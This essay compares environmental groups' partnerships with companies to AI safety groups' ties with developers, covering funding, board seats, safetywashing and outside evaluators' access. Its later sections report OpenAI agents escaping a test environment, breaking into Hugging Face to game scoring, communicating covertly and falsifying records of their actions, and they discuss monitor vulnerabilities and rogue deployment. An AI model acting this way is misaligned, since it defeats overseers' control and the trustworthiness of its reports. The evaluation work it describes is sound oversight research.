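If Haines is right, his findings still give some support to groups like CCHW, because the radicals took the risks and then lost income while the moderates' income grew. Haines treats more outside money as a benefit to the moderates, but Francis's history of the NAACP shows that donors can also use that money to change a group's priorities.

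Experiments can better separate cause from effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group with either moderate or radical goals and either peaceful or radical tactics. The radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

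In the first experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. Support for the other group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain. Radical goals without radical tactics had no clear effect on support. In the second experiment, on climate groups, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. The moderates' gain in both experiments was about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between participants.

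Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favor this result, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. In ordinary life, people may remember only that some environmentalists poured blood on a truck, and think less of all of them. We can also learn little about the McDonald's case from these experiments, because picketing a restaurant and mailing used foam to an executive are much closer to the peaceful tactics in the study than to the radical ones. CCHW's pressure on the company could also have helped EDF even if the public's opinion of EDF did not change.

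Lyon's account in Resources fits that case better, because it is about how a company responds to pressure. "Bad cops" such as Greenpeace threaten a company with boycotts or bad publicity, while "good cops" such as EDF offer it technical help and an endorsement. Lyon notes that giving in to a threat can be risky, because campaigners like to target companies that have shown they will change. The company must then keep making concessions or earn a reputation for refusing them.

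Pressure sometimes succeeds without a cooperative group to work with the company. In April 1990, after a campaign by the Earth Island Institute, StarKist promised to sell only tuna caught without harming dolphins, and its two main rivals immediately did the same. The three companies sold almost 80% of the canned tuna in the United States, so the campaign changed most of an industry within days, which no EDF partnership in Rome's account did.

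But Rome considers the tuna campaign exceptional. It had a shocking video of dead dolphins, targeted a brand that depended on its reputation for quality, and was helped by a real prospect of federal regulation. A later campaign to make computer companies take back old machines persuaded Dell and Hewlett-Packard but not Apple, which had little to fear because its customers were loyal. Campaigns and partnerships both depend on a company having some reason to change, and neither can always provide one.

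### Partnerships and the case for new laws

Lyon thinks the effect of private deals on lawmaking depends on what government would otherwise do. If an effective law covering all companies is possible, a deal with a few of them may weaken political support for it. If opponents have already blocked the law, the deal may achieve something that nothing else would. A group like EDF has to guess which situation it is in, and its corporate partners may prefer that it guess wrong.

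The Climate Challenge shows that companies do use voluntary programs to avoid laws. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that the utilities' main trade association helped create the program to show that mandatory limits were unnecessary. The Department of Energy said on the program's website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation. Congress passed no limit on greenhouse gases in those years, but it might not have passed one without the program either.

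A voluntary change can also give a company a reason to want a law. Dell sold computers directly to its customers, so it could collect old machines more cheaply than its competitors. After agreeing to do so, it lobbied for a law that would make every manufacturer take back its computers. The effort failed, but the law would have helped Dell by making its competitors spend more. EDF employees told Nichols-Vinueza that they hoped to use partnerships in a similar way, by persuading influential companies to lobby Congress.

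EDF's history does not suggest that partnerships must crowd out laws. President Bush signed the acid rain program into law two weeks after McDonald's gave up its foam boxes, and EDF had worked on both. But the two concerned different industries and different kinds of pollution. Better evidence would be whether cities lost interest in regulating packaging after McDonald's announcement.

Rome thinks that environmentalists should keep working with companies, but that voluntary action can never make the economy sustainable while polluting remains cheaper. He proposes taxes on environmental harm, along with standards that require a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. These proposals resemble the economic incentives Krupp called for in 1986. Rome's criticism therefore applies much more to EDF's corporate partnerships than to its work on emissions trading.

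## How AI safety groups came to work with developers, and who objects

EDF takes no money from the companies it works with. The clearest early case of an AI safety group buying access to a developer involved Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that had begun to fund work on the risks of advanced AI. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a research lab founded in 2015 and then a non-profit. Under the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member.

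Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the money. Its staff reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years, a leading lab would influence events far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They also expected close involvement to help them meet top researchers, make safety research more respectable and learn where the field was heading. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

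Unlike EDF and McDonald's, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had not been enemies before their partnership. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI's leaders shared its values and that it knew of no clear remaining disagreement with them. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication, whereas McDonald's had needed EDF's approval for any marketing that mentioned their partnership.

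The disclosure was commendably frank, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Open Philanthropy relied on its technical advisors for much of its view that OpenAI was one of the two labs that mattered most, and two of those advisors worked at OpenAI.

### What the money bought

The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted something other than cash from Open Philanthropy's grant, and argued that it was getting social validation from the public support of a respected funder of safety work. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. EDF also lent companies its good name, but without paying them.

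Others worried that the grant had helped OpenAI build dangerous technology faster. One participant in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, had gone through old messages and talked to Karnofsky. This person saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it would more likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. In that case, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure non-profit for somewhat longer.

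Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. With these invented numbers, a lab that can afford 100 draws has a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises this to 73%. A lab that can afford 1,000 draws is almost certain to succeed without the extra money.

KTVU's *Live updates* on a later trial reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, put in $38 million in the first years. The $30 million grant was therefore substantial, even though OpenAI's original funders had in theory promised up to $1 billion. The grant probably helped OpenAI, but nobody can say by how much.

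### What the board seat could and could not do

According to the participant who had talked to him, Karnofsky used his board seat to keep raising safety and governance with OpenAI's leaders and to encourage them to spend time on both. That account gives no example of a decision he changed, and its writer was unsure what the law allowed anyone to disclose. EDF's members, by contrast, could read the 42 initiatives that came out of the McDonald's task force.

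Karnofsky invited Helen Toner to take his seat on OpenAI's board, according to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*, and OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September. She worked at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had established with a $55 million grant. The technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley had joined the board in 2018.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. When she resigned from the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." She denied the common assumption that the board's members wanted to slow the company down.

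McCauley gave a fuller account in testimony for Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. She said that the board could oversee OpenAI only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). When asked about his honesty, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

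Musk's lawyers presented much of this evidence to try to win a case. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims were about a charitable trust, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

After dismissing Altman, the board had no way to make employees stay and work for his replacement. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati, who had helped bring him back despite her complaints, said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. Toner and McCauley left the board.

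OpenAI's directors formally had far more power over the company than EDF ever had over McDonald's. EDF could only refuse to endorse the recycling plan, but this mattered because McDonald's wanted the endorsement and its customers already disliked the foam box. At OpenAI, the staff and the main investor both sided with Sam Altman after the board fired him. A board seat gave safety advocates information and a vote, but not control of the researchers, computers or money that OpenAI needed to operate.

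Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of their predecessors. She also said that OpenAI dissolved both her team, which studied how to prepare for very advanced AI, and the team responsible for keeping such AI under human control. She left because she saw no other opportunity there to do the work she wanted to do.

### OpenAI's new structure

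In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns a large stake in it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across both organizations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing the arrangement and obtained commitments about it.

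David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the non-profit had given up significant value in this reorganization, and in a 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he relied on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and Schizer replied that it could have been worth more.

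The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Christiano, one of the two advisors named in the 2017 disclosure, to its board and to the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then worked on testing AI models for the US government. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

Christiano's position has two advantages over Karnofsky's. No outside funder paid for it, and state officials have an interest in whether the committee does its job. But the committee would still face the old problem if it ordered something that most staff and investors opposed.

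### One community on both sides

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI safety already worked like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" that included both Exxon and Greenpeace. In that community, oil executives and environmentalists would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored with protest and become a coal baron.

Alexander's history of the developers explains why. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety and had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from doing great harm. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to start Anthropic, which they promised would be even more careful. Anthropic raised $580 million in an early round, and Alexander says most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists,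 two overlapping groups concerned with AI risk. Effective altruists try to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good.

EDF's staff had no such ties to McDonald's. They had not founded the company, invested in it or shared a house with its managers. EDF's ties to government were sometimes closer, since the wives of both senators behind Project 88 sat on its board. But EDF was trying to influence those senators as policymakers, and they did not own the power plants whose emissions were at issue.

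The overlap makes co-optation harder to recognize because, in Gamson's scheme, a challenger and its opponent are separate. Dario Amodei advised a safety funder in 2017 and now runs Anthropic. One could describe him as a challenger who gained enormous influence or as someone who became what he worried about. Gamson's table has no separate place for either description.

The two sides now have new financial ties. Early investors in Anthropic who cared about safety gain financially if the company grows. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, gives grants for causes including responsible AI. A safety group that accepted such a grant would be in a position like EDF's with the Walton Family Foundation, but the tie would be closer because the OpenAI Foundation also controls the company.

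Some of the industry's money also goes to the other side of the political argument. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. One of its backers is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Some members of the 2007 climate coalition were in a similar position because they paid dues to trade associations that fought the climate bill, though they were companies and Brockman is an individual.

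### The fossil fuel comparison

Alexander used the analogy to ask why AI safety advocates did not treat developers as environmentalists treat oil companies. He argued that doing so would hurt the wrong companies, because shaming works best on those susceptible to it, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, less careful competitors would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, with China perhaps following in 2048.

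He also thought safety advocates had a lot to lose. Developers employed good safety teams, paid them well and let them study the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work, and a hostile campaign might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim."

Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates, and his argument depends heavily on them. A four-year delay might not justify ending up with a less careful developer, but he noted that the real choice could be between 2030 and 2060. Thirty years might be long enough to solve the technical problem. His argument also assumes that the friendly companies would stay more careful than the rest. Campbell's account of OpenAI's dissolved safety teams is some evidence against this assumption, at least for one of the three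 companies.

Others in the field have found the analogy more damning than he did. In a survey quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organization METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Environmentalists could not make oil harmless by working at Exxon, whereas a safety researcher at OpenAI might discover how to make AI systems more reliable, and would need access to its models. Engineers at an airplane manufacturer are a closer comparison for that kind of work, and one Alexander uses himself. But advocates who fear that a single AI failure could end the world do not expect a chance to study it and improve the next system, as people can after an airplane crash.

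### Distrust of all developers

PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, rejects the distinction between careful and careless developers. Felix de Simone, an organizer at its American branch, began his career in environmental policy. He drew the lesson from climate campaigns that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." He told Transformer that companies such as Exxon had lied about what fossil fuels do. He thinks every frontier developer is in the same dangerous race, including those that some safety advocates regard as the good guys.

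Supporters of access can point to what insiders have achieved. Safety researchers persuaded developers to devote significant computing power to alignment. People with similar views helped produce a 2023 executive order under President Biden, a British government institute that tests models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. De Simone's own comparison also allows this reply, because EDF could learn from gas companies' wells without trusting the companies.

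However, several of these gains did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. The methane research suggests a further limit, since researchers got a fuller picture only once they could measure from outside. AI safety groups usually cannot measure what is inside a developer's building that way, so they depend more on permission.

A related argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Training frontier models costs so much that only very large investors can pay for it, and they can take their money elsewhere. Even a developer that cares about safety must therefore behave like an ordinary profit-maximizing company or fall behind. On this view, people should read a developer's policy proposals as lobbying, and should not expect an unusual board or charter to restrain it. The five days in November 2023 are the best evidence for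 this view.

The best reply is that companies have more freedom than the theory implies. Competition is imperfect, employees care about things other than money, and breaking a public promise can damage a company's reputation with customers and staff. Unsafe products are also bad for business, so safety is often profitable. Krupp made the same claim about pollution in 1986, and it was true of smaller napkins at McDonald's. The claim is less convincing when a safeguard is expensive and a competitor is about to release a better model.

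### Pressure on companies

Some advocates want AI safety groups to copy animal welfare campaigners, who have used petitions, protests and bad publicity to get food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. These campaigns often use both what Lyon calls good cops and bad cops. AI safety has many experts and a few protesters, but little steady pressure from professional campaigners.

Skeptics reply that giving in to a campaign costs a food company much less than it would cost a developer. If cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain $5 million a year and a campaign threatens to cost it $8 million, the chain saves money by agreeing. A developer that thinks a three-month delay would cost it $5 billion will not accept one to avoid a campaign that would cost it $8 million.

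But the same race can make a developer vulnerable. If three months are worth $5 billion, a dispute that delays its work by a week costs nearly $400 million. Even a small campaign could therefore matter if it made researchers reluctant to join the company or led a large customer to postpone a contract.

Deciding what to demand is harder. Anyone can check whether a restaurant has stopped buying eggs from caged hens, but campaigners cannot enforce a promise to "develop AI safely", which any company could make. A campaign would therefore need to specify which tests a developer must run, on which models and under whose supervision.

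### Safetywashing

Critics call vague promises of this kind "safetywashing", a term adapted from greenwashing. It means presenting capability work or weak measures as safety to gain trust. Transformer reports a fear that the work of sincere safety researchers could serve this purpose while their employers keep building more powerful models.

A developer can overstate its progress on safety without anyone lying. Suppose it tests how often its model gives truthful answers, the score rises from 60% to 80% between two versions, and it announces progress on safety. But the new model is also larger and has more factual knowledge, and a model of the same size with no special safety training might have scored 78%. In that case, the safety work added two points, and the other 18 came from making the model more capable, which is also what worries safety advocates.

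The remedy, as in evaluating a partnership, is to estimate what would have happened anyway. This is easier for a test score than it was for McDonald's trash, because researchers can compare many models and see whether a supposed safety score simply rises with general ability. If it does, a higher score is weak evidence that the developer is taking more care.

A high correlation does not prove that the test is worthless. People may be safer with a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the developer would have made that change anyway to sell its product, so the improvement should not earn it extra trust. Test scores also cannot show whether a company ignores excellent safety research when deciding what to release, which is the other kind of safetywashing.

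### The argument over a mass movement

Protests against AI companies are still small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Earlier, a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Advocates who want much larger protests often cite the climate movement, in which scientists, lawyers, shareholders and people who block roads share a general goal.

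In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would do more harm than good. He says such a movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while the right policy on AI keeps changing with the technology. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would already be out of date. Supporters also need visible progress, and nobody can see the risk of extinction fall the way road safety campaigners can see deaths fall. He therefore expects such a movement to drift toward more popular causes, such as jobs or general dislike of technology companies.

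Leicht also fears that organizing would spoil existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly, he thinks, because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. He thinks the ban's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as artificial if wealthy safety funders had built it.

Finally, Leicht worries about guilt by association. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult if both rely on the same donors. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but its name still appeared in the coverage.

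Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives the strongest answer to Leicht. He told Transformer that Congress will pass some kind of AI law and that the organized groups that take part will shape it, so the law will leave out safety advocates' concerns if they stay away. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in one 2025 poll, so it may need allies to reach the agenda. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the research group Social Change Lab, adds that experts underestimate how well ordinary people can understand complicated topics.

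EDF's experience gives McCoy some support. The climate coalition of 2007 had expert credibility, favorable polls and friendly executives, much like the assets Leicht wants to protect, but it had nobody to pressure senators when the bill ran into trouble. However, the climate movement that emerged later did not keep the issue from becoming partisan, and de Simone himself says AI campaigners must avoid that outcome "at all costs."

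Alongside experts, Leicht favors narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. This is a sensible compromise for getting particular laws passed, but it is less clear that such groups would ever push for limits on the most powerful models, the main worry of the people who want a movement.

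### The employees' letter

In July 2026 Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of frontier developers. More than 1,200 employees signed it within about a day. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

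News coverage made the open letter sound more drastic than it was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described it as a plea to slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, welcomed it as the most important open letter in years but pointed out that the signers wanted to prepare the means of slowing down, not to slow down now. That wording let people with quite different views sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

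It helped that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of AI at Meta. Alexander had used Meta in 2022 as his example of a careless competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. It is a little odd to call the letter pressure on the companies, since some of the people who run them signed it, and it was addressed to the government and required nothing of any employer.

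The signers also conceded much to people who see developers as ordinary businesses, writing that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If so, a friendly executive or a well-placed director can do little to slow development, and only an agreement that binds competitors can do more. The protesters outside Anthropic in March had similarly asked chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did.

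Employees may have more power than they use when they sign a letter. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed the board's firing of Sam Altman within days by threatening to leave. Nobody made such a threat in July 2026, and organizing one against a company's commercial interests would be much harder than organizing one to defend a popular chief executive.

Safety staff also depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders and warned that the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

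## Outside evaluators and their access to AI companies

An outside evaluator is an organization, independent of an AI developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. It can test a model already on sale without the developer's permission, but needs permission for anything more. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

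The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, where by her own account she was one of the most openly critical employees. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she thought a neutral third party should develop safety tests for AI. METR began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether AI models might secretly work against the people who control them.

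### What evaluators look for

Evaluators usually give an AI system questions or tasks and analyze how it responds. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what a system can do, such as hacking into a computer, while others check for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things it wasn't asked to do. Evaluators may also examine a company's safeguards.

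An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to do something or is holding back. It helps to see the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Training records can show whether the same behavior happened before, and internal documents let an evaluator check the company's claims against its evidence.

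Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to catch rare failures. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator with time for 200 runs has an 82% chance of missing it. With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from testing single models to testing groups of agents.

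### From GPT-4 to risk reports

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. The evaluators said afterwards that to judge the model reliably, they would need to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further) themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this caveat and stresses that METR had not claimed to audit or oversee any company. METR had worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither had formally committed to giving it access.

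METR also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since then, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. Many people in AI safety wrongly assumed that it still had access. A developer can end an informal arrangement with an evaluator by releasing its next model without inviting the evaluator to test it.

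By 2025 evaluators were getting more access. OpenAI said it had given METR, Apollo and others both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidate, according to *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades them on safety. This addressed one of the complaints about the GPT-4 tests.

According to its *Updates*, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the developer's own staff are using it. That October, METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, a document in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR found Anthropic's redactions to the public version justified on balance. Both the report and the review were revised several times during the process.

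A later review was much less favorable. In May 2026 METR examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic provided, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and noted its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

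This is good evidence that METR will criticize a company it depends on for access. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR's staff work inside the company five months later.

In the same month METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a broader assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence it might disclose, but METR said they had no editorial control. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," in which AI agents operate without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR thanked the companies for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier work, and tentatively planned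 to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

Outside evaluators can have access to a model and still not measure it well. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but cautioned that its measurements were not robust.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

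OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The investigators could not look into how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

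METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the full chains of thought. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had also removed its own researchers' access to that model.

The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They asked for more complete data and received a much larger set on the third visit. Without that visit, they would have had only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used.

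The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some records of their own actions, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

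Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Even if each transcript contained only a million words, a person reading 15,000 words an hour would need more than 40 working years to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

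OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to say whether any important redactions remained unexplained, and they said none did. They also acknowledged that METR needs good relationships with developers and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

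That is a rare first-hand account of how access can soften criticism. Livesey could not find one for McDonald's. The investigators' frankness is a reason to trust them, although readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without the access.

The terms also fell short of what METR had proposed in July, before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough inquiry would let researchers run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and some of the interviews. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board,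 the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent, and the access was fairly generous given that OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's development and investigate problems that a test just before release would miss.

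Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were difficult. Both companies at first sought significant control over publication because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks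 the redactions were justified.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, of which only METR has reached the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

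Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks to spot dangers early. It admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Most importantly, a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave, while Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement.

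Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Its work with the consulting firm Accenture does not fit this condition well. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pays for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained to use Claude, its AI model, partly to help clients use it. Accenture could lose business if its evaluators damaged Claude's reputation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

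### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI had already tried a limited form of embedding. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers used OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations.

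On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the groups would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The details of the agreements vary considerably.

Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert OpenAI's control and whether demanding tests provoke models to try. They will also assess whether models have done this inside the company and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavorable.

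A stricter rule applies to interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the findings. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

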